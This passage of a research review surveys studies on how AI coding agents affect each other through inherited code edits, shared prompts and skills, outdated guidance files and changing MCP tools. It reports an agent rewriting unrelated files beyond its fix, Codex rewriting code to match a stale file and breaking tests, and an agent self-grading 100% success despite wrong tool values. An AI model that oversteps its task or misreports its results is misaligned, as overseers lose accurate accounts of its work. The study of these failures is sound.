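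Some edits cause trouble because they change too much. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that fixed a bug and also rewrote three unrelated files. The next bug involved two of those files, and all eight of its tests failed. Across seven models, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from the developers' earlier fixes and 36.5% when they started from their own. This drop is much larger than the one in SWE-Maintain, perhaps because Jin and colleagues chose bugs whose fixes touched the same code. They also kept only series in which a trial model had fixed more than half of the bugs when starting from the developers' code.

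### Does this apply to different agents?

Neither SWE-Maintain nor CodeThread had one model build on another's work. Their results are still somewhat relevant to that case, because SWE-Maintain started the later agent in a fresh session, where it knew no more about the earlier edit than a different model would have. The main difference is that two runs of the same model are likely to misunderstand the same things. Another model might notice the missing newlines, or it might find the first model's code harder to follow.

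Agents tend to copy code they did not write. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to add a function to a small web service that the researchers had built. With no examples to follow, all four agents made the same choices, such as returning a task's ID as a number rather than text. When the existing functions all did the opposite, the agents followed them in 359 of 360 trials. The instructions told the agents to follow the existing code's conventions, and both options were correct, so the experiment does not show that agents copy defects this readily. It does suggest that the python_unidiff agent would have copied its method from another author too.

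More direct evidence comes from Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, who interrupted one model partway through a task and had another finish it. In one version of the experiment, the second model received the edited files but no record of the first model's work:

| First model | Second model | Second model working alone | Second model continuing from the edits |
|---|---|---|---|
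| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.2% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.7% | 79.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.6% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.6% | 75.4% |

In each pair, the stronger model did worse when it inherited the other's edits, and the weaker model did better. Another agent's edits can therefore help or harm the agent that inherits them, depending on their quality. Ganz and colleagues did not have a model take over its own interrupted edits, so they can't tell whether unfamiliar code is a problem in itself. The second model was also finishing the first model's task, whereas the later agents in SWE-Maintain had a new one. In a similar experiment, *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) found that notes or logs from the first agent saved the second much work but had a smaller and less consistent effect on whether it succeeded.

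In real projects, agents may mostly inherit edits made by the same coding product. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) examined later fixes to agents' merged pull requests from late 2024 and the first half of 2025. The odds that a pull request needed a fix within 30 days were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people working in the same projects. Of the fixes to agents' work, 69.6% came from the product that wrote the pull request, 27.4% from people, and 3.0% from a different product. SWE-Maintain's arrangement, in which a system builds on its own edits, was therefore close to the norm for repairs at that time. The figures do not show who built new features on unnoticed defects.

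## How do edits to shared prompts and skills change other agents?

The agent in the python_unidiff episode had to find and open a faulty function before it could copy the method. Instructions spread more easily because an agent receives its system prompt and its project's guidance file without looking for them. Editing either one changes the input to every task that loads it, including tasks unrelated to the reason for the edit.

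### How shared text reaches a model

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) recorded the first request that each release of five coding agents sent to its model. For the latest Claude Code release they sampled, the request was 74,078 characters long, and 21 of those characters came from the user's message. The system prompt made up 13% of the request and tool definitions 77%. They ran the agents in an empty folder, so in a real project the guidance file would make the request longer.

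Xu and Wu (2026) report in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* that Claude Code places CLAUDE.md in a message directly after the system prompt, with a note that the model must follow the instructions "exactly as written". Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, does much the same with AGENTS.md but leaves out the emphatic note. Different agents may also load the same text. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) reports 2,388 projects that have both files. In 1,540 projects, CLAUDE.md defers to AGENTS.md, often through a link or an import, so an edit that Codex makes to AGENTS.md can also reach Claude Code.

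*Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that agents load skills in stages. The model's input includes the name and description of every installed skill from the start. The body, which contains the instructions, is added only when the agent decides to use the skill, and any attached files only when the agent needs them. An edit to the description therefore affects every agent that has the skill installed, while an edit to the body affects only the agents that open it.

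Irrelevant text in an agent's input can change its behavior, while a function that no agent calls has no effect. A language model computes each word of its reply from everything in its input, including the irrelevant parts. Models learn to give those parts little weight, but they do so imperfectly. *The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which irrelevant sentences in a math problem made models reason worse.

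Suppose the furniture shop's billing agent had left list_orders unchanged and instead added "Ignore cancelled orders" to a guidance file that all the shop's agents load. The invoices would be correct, but the refund agent would also read the instruction and might stop looking for deposits to return. Agents that have never used list_orders would read it too. Adding "when writing invoices" would limit the instruction to the billing agent's task, but only if the other agents interpreted it as intended.

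### The Claude Code length limit

*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic's postmortem from April 2026, documents a real case. The company was about to release Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to write longer responses than its predecessor. To shorten them, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that began "Length limits: keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and capped final responses at 100 words "unless the task requires more detail".

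Anthropic tested the new prompt for several weeks and saw no regressions in the evaluations it ran. It shipped the line with Opus 4.7 on April 16. While investigating complaints about Claude Code, its engineers ran a wider range of tests and removed lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect. On one test, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each scored 3% lower with the length limit, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20. A drop of that size is hard to tell from chance without many runs, and the earlier evaluations may also have lacked the kind of task that the line made worse.

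The complaints are poor evidence about the length limit, since many came before it. Anthropic traced them to the limit and two earlier changes. On March 4 it lowered the default amount of reasoning, and on March 26 it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Together the three changes affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK (a kit for building other agents) and Claude Cowork, but not the API through which developers call the models directly. Each change reached different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a general and inconsistent decline.

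Anthropic wrote the length limit for Opus 4.7, but Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 received it too. According to the postmortem, the limit hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, much as code edits can interfere with each other. The same limit might have been harmless in a different prompt. Anthropic has since added guidance to its CLAUDE.md file that model-specific changes should apply only to the model they target, and it now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever the system prompt changes.

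Anthropic doesn't explain why a length limit made the models worse at coding. The text an agent writes between tool calls becomes part of its input at the next step, so the limit may have hurt coding by shortening the agent's working notes.

Anthropic made this change to its own products and does not report that an AI agent made the edit. The case therefore shows how a prompt edit can affect many systems that depend on it, but not how often agents affect each other this way.

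### How instructions change over time

Vendors revise these instructions regularly. Paixão and colleagues compared 1,867 pairs of consecutive releases and found that 29% differed in their instructions or tool definitions. Most changes were small, with a median of 0.6% to 2.0% of the request, depending on the agent. But for each agent, 5 to 10 releases accounted for half of the characters edited, so a user may see months of minor changes and then a large one.

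Some of these edits affect the code that later agents inherit. Claude Code's rule on comments changed five times. The strictest version, found in 186 of the 493 captured releases, forbade comments unless the user asked for them. In recent releases, the rule is to match the amount of commenting in the existing code. An agent that follows the strict rule leaves less explanation for the next agent to work on the code.

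The researchers also looked for the reasons behind 496 changes, mostly pull requests, in the four agents whose source code is public. Developers explained why the instructions had changed in 48% of them, explained only the accompanying code change in another 42%, and gave no reason in the rest. Without a recorded reason, someone who later wants to shorten the instructions may be unable to tell which lines still matter. This may be one reason CLAUDE.md files tend to accumulate instructions, as reported in a study summarized in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026). The same study found that recording the reason for an instruction can make it easier to remove later.

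Paixão and colleagues did not measure whether any of these changes altered behavior. Wang and colleagues tested this for skills by giving models the same request with an old and a new version of a real skill. The revisions came from public projects, where more than a third of the commits that revised a skill carried the signature of an AI agent or an automated account. Agents therefore already edit instructions that other agents may load.

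A revision to one of these skills, for organizing notes, added an instruction to read an index of current projects. Across 16 open-weight models, 0 of 80 answers mentioned the index with the old version and 43 of 80 did with the new one. Across all the revisions tested, adding a rule raised these models' compliance with it by 41 percentage points. When agents could decide whether to open the skill, the gain in required actions was about half as large. Human judges who did not know which version an agent had used rated the final results correct about 10 percentage points more often with the new version.

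These results show that small edits to a skill can change what agents do, often for the better. However, the researchers wrote every request so that the new rule would apply. Harm to other agents is more likely to appear in requests the rule wasn't meant for.

### Skills that help some tasks and break others

Tank and Nama tested the wider effect of adding skills. They ran the same agents on the same tasks with and without them and compared the results task by task. A gain is a task that an agent fails without skills and solves with them, and a regression is the reverse. The change in the success rate is then

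(gains − regressions) / number of tasks.

The study tested three agents on 94 questions about US Treasury documents and 392 spreadsheet tasks. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4-mini, and OpenCode with MiniMax-M2.7. Each agent first worked without skills. The researchers collected the causes of its failures, and three automatic skill-writing tools each turned these into a library of skills. Each agent faced all 486 tasks under four conditions (without skills and with each of the three libraries), for 5,832 runs in total. The libraries are an example of AI-written text changing an agent's later work, although each was made for the agent that received it.

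All 18 combinations of agent, library and type of task had regressions. Four of the totals show how much an average can hide:

| Agent | Skill-writing tool | Tasks | Gains | Regressions | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic's | 392 spreadsheet tasks | 59 | 16 | +11.0 points |
| OpenCode | OpenAI's | 392 spreadsheet tasks | 45 | 41 | +1.0 points |
| Codex | OpenAI's | 392 spreadsheet tasks | 30 | 27 | +0.8 points |
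| All three | All three | 4,374 comparisons | 553 | 324 | +5.2 points |

The regressions canceled 59% of the gains. With OpenCode, the success rate barely changed, although 86 tasks had a different outcome. If each of those tasks had belonged to a different agent, the library would have helped 45 agents and harmed 41, but the average would have shown only a slight improvement.

The skills may not have caused all 324 regressions, because Tank and Nama ran each task only once per condition. An agent that solves a task half the time will succeed in the first run and fail in the second a quarter of the time by chance alone. The grading program also could not evaluate some spreadsheet formulas and marked correct answers wrong, which explains at least 32 of the 243 regressions on spreadsheet tasks. After a correction for testing 18 combinations, only three of the overall improvements were statistically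 significant, all for Claude Code on spreadsheets.

To find out how skills might cause regressions, Tank and Nama compared the records of the runs with and without skills for all 81 regressions on the Treasury questions. They identified three mechanisms:

- In grounding displacement, the agent opens a skill whose procedure leads it to the wrong input. One question asked for the difference in public-works spending between 1934 and 1946. Without skills, the agent correctly subtracted 407 from 549 and answered 142. After following two skills it read 949 for 1934 and answered 542.
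- In verification displacement, the skill's procedure replaces a check that the agent would otherwise have made on its answer. In a question about spending on US courts, the agent used a wrong growth figure and finished without verifying its result.
- In description-only influence, which they call "skill-description osmosis", the agent never opens a skill but still behaves differently because the descriptions are in its input.

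Grounding displacement accounted for 59 of the 81 cases and description-only influence for 14. Three cases combined a grounding error with a missing check, and five fitted none of the mechanisms. Grounding displacement is the easiest to investigate because the run's record shows which skill the agent opened and which figure it then used. All the labels are observational, though, since one author assigned them after reading the records and nobody changed the wording of a skill to see whether the error went away.

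### When a skill's description is enough

A shared skill's description can influence an agent that never opens the skill, and a record of which agents opened it would not show this influence. An agent could add a skill for its own work and affect another agent that never uses it.

Tank and Nama's clearest example is a question about the average rate of customs duty. Without skills, Claude Code correctly answered 37.708%. With any of the three skill libraries installed, it answered 38.757%, although it opened none of the skills. Some of the skill descriptions contained the words "revised" and "customs", and the researchers think these led the agent to use a revised set of figures. In a spreadsheet task, OpenCode had to enter "the number of the last day" in a range of dates. Without skills, it entered 10, the day of the month. With any of the libraries installed, it entered 45301, the number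 Excel uses to store the full date. One skill description was about number formats, and the agent again opened no skills.

Tank and Nama counted a changed result as a case only if the same task failed with several libraries or the change matched an idea in one of the descriptions. They regard the identical wrong answers as evidence against chance, but the three comparisons in each example all use the same single run without skills as their baseline. If the agent usually answers 38.757% and that one run happened to go better, the results would look the same. Repeating the run without skills 20 times would be a simple way to check this. The customs question also supplies three of the 14 cases, one for each library.

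The skill descriptions may help more often than they harm. With the library from Anthropic's tool, OpenCode newly solved 62 spreadsheet tasks, and it opened no skill in 52 of them. These gains, too, may be due to chance.

*MedSkill-E²* (2026) provides more controlled evidence about descriptions, from an experiment with skills for medical tasks. Accuracy was 88.5% after revising only the descriptions, 52.9% after revising only the bodies, and 96.6% after revising both. In the description-only condition, however, the agent could still open the body. In another test, accuracy on 87 tasks fell from 92.0% to 50.6% when the agent could see the revised descriptions but not the rest of the skills. The descriptions thus seem to have helped largely by leading the agent to read the body, which is a different effect from the one in the customs question.

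Tank and Nama recommend testing agents with no skills, with descriptions only, and with complete skills. The difference between the first two conditions would directly measure how much the descriptions alone influence agents, provided that each task runs many times.

### Skills that agents write for one another

In some systems, agents write skills as they work and share them with the group. *OpenKAGE* (2026) describes groups of three agents that spent 30 simulated days in an open world and shared a library of skills written as code. In 62% to 65% of skill calls, an agent used a skill that another agent had written. With one of the models tested, agents revised 160 of their own skills, some of them several times. One skill for placing blocks failed in one of its first four calls. The agent that wrote it added a check for solid ground underneath, and the next 14 calls succeeded.

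This is direct evidence that one agent's edits can reach other agents, and in the block-placing case the edit probably helped them. But *OpenKAGE* counts a call as failed only if it raised an error, so a revised skill that ran normally but did something its other users did not expect would count as a success.

A faulty skill can also harm an agent that never loads it. In *Which Agent's Skill Should Change?* (2026), one agent searched a long conversation for relevant messages and a second used them to answer questions. The researchers deliberately gave the agents some harmful skills. When asked how someone named John would share a recipe, the first agent found the message that posed the question but not the reply, so the second lacked the evidence it needed. One automatic repair method merged the faulty skill with a helpful one, and the first agent then fetched the reply as well. The edit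 to the first agent's instructions affected the second agent's results, much as list_orders affected the shop's forecasting agent, which never called it.

Mistakes in early skills can persist through a long series of tasks. *SKILLFLOW* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 166 tasks in 20 groups. Agents started each group with no skills and could add, revise or delete skills after every task. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 118 tasks this way, up from 104 without skills, while GPT-5.3 Codex solved 77, down from 87.

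From the records of these runs, Zhao and colleagues concluded that once an agent had written an incorrect skill, it often repeated the error in later tasks. They also found that models differed more in whether they could recognize and repair bad skills than in whether they could write skills. The study does not establish how much of GPT-5.3 Codex's decline came from faulty skills, because the researchers did not repeat the tasks with those skills corrected. Of the other 10 models, six improved, one stayed the same and three each lost a single task. Each model inherited only its own skills, so the experiment did not test whether one model's mistake would mislead another.

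Even a correct skill may not suit every agent. In *FederatedSkill*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) had agents with different models and surrounding programs exchange edits to their skills. A coordinating agent then adapted the edits for each recipient. Agents performed 12.2% better on average with these adapted libraries than with one common library. An edit that helps the agent that wrote it may therefore help other agents less, although this comparison does not show that the common library harmed any of them.

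### Skills left out of date by code releases

An agent can also make a shared skill wrong without editing it. Suppose the refund agent uses a skill with instructions to call list_orders and look for cancelled orders. If the billing agent removes cancelled orders from its results, those instructions no longer work. The skill still loads normally, and neither agent receives an error.

In *Repo2Skill-Evo*, Duan, Shi and colleagues (2026) call this silent staleness. They studied 105 transitions from one official release to another across 57 public projects. For each transition, two models each drafted a set of skills describing how to use the old release, and an expert chose the better set and corrected it. The researchers then identified every line that the new release had made wrong, a median of 92 per transition. They had selected releases that were likely to affect the skills, so the study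 does not show how often an ordinary release affects them.

Six models then tried to update the skills. Each received the old skills and the complete list of code changes. If *G* is the set of outdated lines and *R* is the set of old lines that a model changed or deleted, the score is

*F*₁ = 2 × (lines in both *G* and *R*) / (lines in *G* + lines in *R*).

Suppose a set of skills has 92 outdated lines, and a model changes 100 lines, of which 69 are outdated. The model has missed 23 outdated lines and changed 31 that were not outdated, so it scores 138/192, or about 72%. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 69.7%, and the weakest, MiniMax-M2.5, averaged 29.9%.

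The models failed in different ways. MiniMax-M2.5 found only 22.6% of the outdated lines. GPT-5.4 found the most, 74.6%, but changed nearly three lines for every outdated line. Some of those extra edits may have been harmless rewording, which still lowers the score. On 20 of the hardest transitions, telling the models which skill files needed attention raised the average score from 32.8% to 45.0%, so finding the right file was only part of the difficulty. Newer models may do better.

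The researchers did not test whether the outdated skills caused agents to fail, but Xu and Wu tested something similar with guidance files. They built 40 small Python projects in which the file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might specify print statements in a project that had moved to a logging system. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each project.

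The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex rewrote the existing code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, agents almost always copied the existing code instead, but their instructions told them to. Xu and Wu argue that agents favored the guidance file because it reaches the model as an instruction, while the code arrives as the output of a tool. Developers train models to give instructions priority over tool output so that text hidden in a file or web page cannot take control of the agent.

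Outdated guidance also occurs in real projects. For 13 days after the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a framework for building web pages, one of its skill files for agents still listed version 18. Xu and Wu also cite a check of 356 public projects, 23.0% of which had guidance files that seemed to refer to code that no longer existed.

In the experiment, adding one sentence to the user's own guidance file largely solved the problem. It told agents that existing code takes precedence when it disagrees with the documentation, and that they should report each disagreement. The agents then followed the code in 91.4% of their choices and never rewrote it to match the documentation. But the documentation was the outdated source in all 40 projects. When a team is halfway through adopting a new convention, the documentation may be right while most of the code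 is still old, and the same sentence would lead agents to copy the old code.

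## What happens when a shared tool changes?

A tool consists of text that the agent reads, as it would a skill, and a program that runs elsewhere. An update can change either part without the other. Many tools come from MCP servers, programs that offer tools to agents through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. Several agents can use the same server, so an update can reach all of them.

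### How a tool call works

*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) describes how a model calls a tool. The program surrounding the model first requests a list of tools from the server. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which lists the inputs, their types and which are required. The program adds all of this to the model's input. To use a tool, the model replies with the tool's name and a value for each input it sets, and the program passes these to the server, which runs the tool.

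A tool call normally contains only the tool's name and the input values. It doesn't identify the description the model read or the version of the code it described, so the server can't check whether the model wrote the call for the version that is about to run.

Suppose the furniture shop offers list_orders as a tool on an MCP server. Four kinds of change could affect the refund agent:

| What changes | Example | What the refund agent can notice |
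|---|---|---|
| Description | "Lists all orders" becomes "Lists active orders" | The new wording, once the tool list reloads |
| Inputs | The input "month" becomes "period" | An error, if the agent still sends "month" |
| Implementation | The tool's code drops cancelled orders | Only a shorter list |
| Service behind the tool | The order database moves cancelled orders to an archive | Only a shorter list |

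*Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) describes an example of the last kind, in which a service behind a tool began returning decimals instead of percentages, so 75 became 0.75. No error appeared, but a monitoring agent noticed the shift in the tool's logged outputs.

Public records capture only some of these changes. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined the public MCP registry, a catalog of 21,643 servers as of August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or web address. In 4.2% of cases, the server had moved to a different host under the same name. The registry doesn't store the definitions of individual tools, so it doesn't show whether a tool had gained an input or a new description.

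### Simulated updates in MCPEvol-Bench

In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced 515 MCP servers through 9,273 published versions. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the tools each server started with and deprecated another 22.1%. The most common changes were rewording a tool's description and adding a new tool.

Many old versions no longer ran, so the researchers simulated updates instead. They had Claude Opus 4.5 edit the code of 123 servers, making one of 11 kinds of change in each round. Its instructions were to keep the original functions working, and another model tested the results. Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks with the original servers, with the servers after three rounds of updates, and with the servers after five. A separate model graded how fully each answer met the request, on a scale from 1 to 10:

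| Model | Original servers | After three rounds | After five rounds | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.88 | 3.93 | +2.3% |

The percentages are changes in the average grade, so they don't mean that GPT-5.4 failed 13.7% more tasks. Llama did poorly on these tasks from the start, so its stable grade isn't evidence that it is resilient.

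Here a model wrote the updates and other models had to use the results, so the experiment is closer to one agent's edit affecting another than a study of human developers would be. But Claude Opus 4.5 was imitating developers on request, not improving a tool for its own work, and it may have made changes that nobody needed.

For the three strongest models, errors in choosing a tool or formatting a call did not rise significantly, but errors in planning and in interpreting results each rose by about 35%. In one task, the agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original tool, it searched by city and got all the trains. An update then added a note to one input's description saying that another tool could look up station codes. The agent could still have searched by name, but it looked up codes, searched only one station in each city and missed the trains that used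 other stations. Its grade fell from a perfect score to 5.

Smaller models can fail at an earlier step. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B after renaming inputs, leaving outdated examples in descriptions and adding irrelevant tools. An automatic check of the call could detect most of the model's failures. A layer that repaired such calls before they ran raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.3% on one test and from 58.0% to 80.5% on another, without retraining.

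### Which updates lowered the grades

In MCPEvol-Bench, adding a tool lowered the grade most, by an estimated 0.96 points, followed by adding a tool and revising related descriptions (0.90) and rewriting a tool's description (0.81). Replacing a tool (+0.10), removing unneeded inputs (+0.08) and removing a tool (−0.13) made little difference.

New tools and new wording can influence an agent in the same way as skill descriptions, even if every old call still works. The results above are the opposite of what a programmer might expect, because in ordinary code adding a function is usually safe and removing one is dangerous.

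The simulated removals moved a tool's essential functions into another tool, so the result for removals probably understates the harm of deleting a tool along with its function. The estimates are also rough, because when a server had gone through several kinds of change, Liu and colleagues divided the difference in grade equally among them. If adding a tool and removing an input together lowered the grade by 1 point, each would count as −0.5, even if the new tool had caused the whole loss.

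The researchers also compared current servers with 50 real historical versions on 86 tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 with the current versions and 6.63 with the old ones, and both Claude models also did worse with the old versions. Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation that the problem exists outside their simulation. It does confirm that agents are sensitive to a tool's version, but here scores were higher with the developers' updated versions. The choice of tasks may explain part of both findings. The researchers wrote the tasks for one set of servers and kept only those its tools could solve, which would put any other version, older or newer, at a disadvantage.

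Giving GPT-5.4 a memory of earlier work raised its grade on the most heavily updated servers from 6.24 to 6.71, and adding a reflection step raised it to 6.60. These additions might have helped just as much with the original servers. All the models in the study now have successors, and the smaller drop for Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that newer models' grades may fall less.

### When a valid call changes meaning

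A better model helps less when the tool changes after the model has formed its call. Kim and Kang found an example in GitHub's official MCP server, whose tool for creating repositories has an optional input called "private". A call that omits this input creates a public repository in version 1.3 but a private one in version 1.4.

An agent that has read the description from version 1.4 can reasonably leave the input out when it wants a private repository. If version 1.3 then runs the call, the code becomes public, with no error because both versions accept the call. An update in the usual direction is less dangerous, since a call written for version 1.3 and run by version 1.4 would only make a repository private when the agent wanted it public.

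A call can reach the older version if somebody reverses an update while the call is waiting for approval, or if both versions run side by side during a gradual rollout. Kim and Kang reproduced both situations. For the rollout, they ran two copies of each version and distributed calls among them at random. Whenever a call formed for version 1.4 reached version 1.3, it requested a public repository. The same happened to every waiting call after they reversed an update. They intercepted the requests, so no repository became public. They do not report a case from real use.

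Microsoft's MCP server for its Azure cloud had a similar problem when a test release changed the default for public network access from on to off.

In other cases, even the description stayed the same, so comparing the old and new descriptions would not have revealed the change. An older version of a server for Git treated one input as a command-line option and created a file, while a newer version rejected the same call. An older version of DBHub, a database server, could change data in its supposedly read-only mode.

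GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent model, had the same problem in a test with an invented tool. It left out the recipient because the tool's description gave a safe default. The researchers changed the default while each call was waiting for permission, and all 12 calls went to the new recipient. The server had announced that its tools had changed, but the surrounding program kept the call the model had already formed.

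The simplest precaution is to set important inputs explicitly. A call with "private: true" requests a private repository from both versions. This works only for choices the interface offers, so it would not have helped with the Git or DBHub servers.

### Tying a call to its implementation

Kim and Kang propose a more general remedy, formation-consistent dispatch, which ties a waiting call to the implementation that the model formed it for. It works in four steps:

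1. When the model forms a call, the surrounding program records the description that the model read and the exact implementation behind it, including its settings.
2. The program can also approve one specific replacement at this point, provided that an analysis of the replacement's source code finds this particular call safe.
3. The original implementation executes the call if it is still available. The approved replacement may do so only after the original has completely shut down.
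4. Just before the call takes effect, a final check confirms which implementation is running.

Let *C* be the set of effects that the call is allowed to have, and let *S* be the set of effects that the analysis predicts if the replacement executes it. The program approves the replacement only if

*S* ⊆ *C*,

which means that every predicted effect is an allowed one. For a call that omits "private" under version 1.4, *C* includes creating a private repository but not a public one. Under version 1.3, *S* contains the creation of a public repository, so the program refuses. With "private: true", *S* contains only the creation of a private repository, and the program approves. If somebody approves another replacement later, the approval applies only to new calls.

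In the main test, the researchers formed six calls for version 1.4, shut that version down and left version 1.3 running. Three of the calls included "private: true" and three omitted the input:

| Policy | Calls with "private: true" completed | Calls without it completed | Public repositories requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow only the original version | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Allow version 1.3 for every call | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 |
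| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

Allowing only the original version was equally safe, but the agent had to form all six calls again and get them approved again. With formation-consistent dispatch, it had to do this only for the three unsafe calls. Six calls are enough to show that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often it would be useful.

Its protection depends on source code analysis. For each tool, somebody must write and review a profile that specifies which code to examine and which effects to look for. If the profile misses an effect, *S* will be incomplete and the program may approve an unsafe call. Kim and Kang wrote profiles for four tools and applied them to 32 official releases. The profiles handled 29 without adjustment. The other three had reorganized the relevant code, so the system left them for manual review. The researchers chose releases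 around known changes in behavior, so 29 in 32 is not an estimate of the success rate for releases in general.

The protection added little delay when everything ran on one machine. On a system of several machines, it added about 10 milliseconds to calls sent one at a time. With 32 calls running at once, that system handled 63% as many calls per second as it did without the protection.

### Responses that drift under a fixed version

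Recording a server's version isn't enough to identify an implementation, because the server may depend on other software and online services. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded how 59 tools from 16 public MCP servers responded to a set of inputs, then sent the same inputs eleven more times over eleven weeks. The recorded version of every server stayed the same throughout.

They measured drift by comparing each new response with the original one, after removing details such as timestamps that always vary. If *d*ᵢ is the difference for input *i*, from 0 for identical responses to 1 for completely different ones, the drift over *m* inputs is

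*D* = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₘ) / *m*.

If one response in ten is completely different and the rest are identical, *D* = 0.1.

Seven of the 59 tools drifted by more than their normal variation. Three of these reported the weather, so their responses were supposed to change. Three others changed after the researchers reinstalled their servers at the same recorded versions. The servers' developers had allowed a range of versions of an input-checking library, so reinstalling a server can install a different version of the library. In these three tools, only the wording of error messages changed, but an agent that uses an error message to decide its next step might still behave differently.

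The seventh tool recommends pages from Amazon's cloud documentation. Its drift rose from 0.10 after one day to 0.54 after 22 days and 1.00 after 55 days, while two other tools on the same server did not change. The researchers attribute the drift to the online service behind the tool but couldn't identify the cause. They found no evidence of malice in any of the seven cases.

The seven cases show that a tool's responses can change even when its version does not, but 7 in 59 is a poor estimate of how often harmful drift occurs. Most of the changes were expected or confined to error messages. But ten of the tools returned an error for every test input, so changes in their normal responses would have gone unnoticed. The sample also left out tools that require an account or can modify data.

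ProbeID uses the same comparison to guard against changed tools. Before an agent relies on a tool, the system sends the tool test inputs and blocks it if the responses differ too much from the original record. To test this safeguard, the researchers replaced four servers with altered copies, as a malicious update might. The copies had the same descriptions but sometimes returned wrong values. An agent running Qwen2.5-32B then worked on 16 tasks. Without the check, it received wrong values in 93 of 1,476 calls, affecting 15 tasks. With the check, it received them in 20 of 1,159 calls, affecting 9 tasks, and the system blocked 102 other calls. The system blocked no calls when the servers were unaltered.

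All the remaining wrong values came from two tools. One performed calculations on stored data, but the test inputs referred to data that didn't exist, so the original and the altered copy returned the same error. The other had only seven possible test inputs, none of which triggered the altered behavior. More tests of the same kind would not have caught either alteration.

The benchmark recorded a 100% success rate in every condition, including one where 15 of 16 tasks had received wrong values. The same model did the work and judged whether it succeeded, and it had no record of the correct values. A team that monitored only whether its agents finished their tasks would have seen no problem.

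The check can also require up to 512 test calls each time. A stricter comparison that required identical responses protected the agent about as well with 32 calls. Neither comparison distinguishes a harmful change from a deliberate improvement, so someone has to review the tool's behavior and record it again after a legitimate update.

### Repairs that run but give wrong results

When an update breaks an agent's code, the agent may repair it so that it runs without errors but no longer does its job. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, studied such repairs by having models adapt existing programs to 60 documented changes in Python, the JavaScript system Node.js and the database SQLite. Because human developers had made the changes, the study is evidence about how an agent responds to a changed component, not about agents' edits to shared components.

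One change made Python's sum() function more accurate. Adding 0.1 ten times with sum() gives 0.9999999999999999 in version 3.9 and 1.0 in version 3.12. The new result is wrong for a program that must match totals already stored in a ledger, but a repair could restore the old one by adding the numbers one at a time in a loop. Adding 0.1 ten times would show whether the program still uses sum(), while adding 20 and 30 would not, because both methods return 50.

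The researchers called ordinary inputs "typical" and inputs chosen to trigger the documented change "edge" inputs. In the first experiment, they listed possible code fragments for each repair, ran every combination and used hidden tests to see which were correct. A check with typical inputs accepted 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one edge input, written from the release note, reduced this to 6.5% without making the check reject any more correct repairs.

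The 41.0% depends on which wrong repairs the researchers included. With a larger set of fragments it fell to 27.8%, mostly because the additional wrong repairs were easier to catch. It also doesn't show how often models make such mistakes. For that, the researchers had three models write complete programs, with 208 attempts each. They then examined the wrong programs that ran without errors on the typical input:

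| Model | Wrong programs | Accepted with typical inputs | Accepted with an edge input added |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 43 | 51.7% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 65 | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23 | 71.3% | 48.1% |

GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the fewest wrong programs, but they were the hardest to catch, perhaps because a stronger model makes subtler mistakes. Wrong programs that passed the check fell only from 8.2% to 5.8% of all its attempts. The sample is small, with 23 programs covering nine of the documented changes, and the study did not test the most capable models on repairs.

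Hidden tests can show that a repair is wrong only if the tests are fair. An AI audit flagged 20 of the 73 sets of tests as stricter than the task required. Three people, including the study's first author, reviewed 40 of the sets, 11 of which had been flagged this way, and upheld none of the 11 objections.

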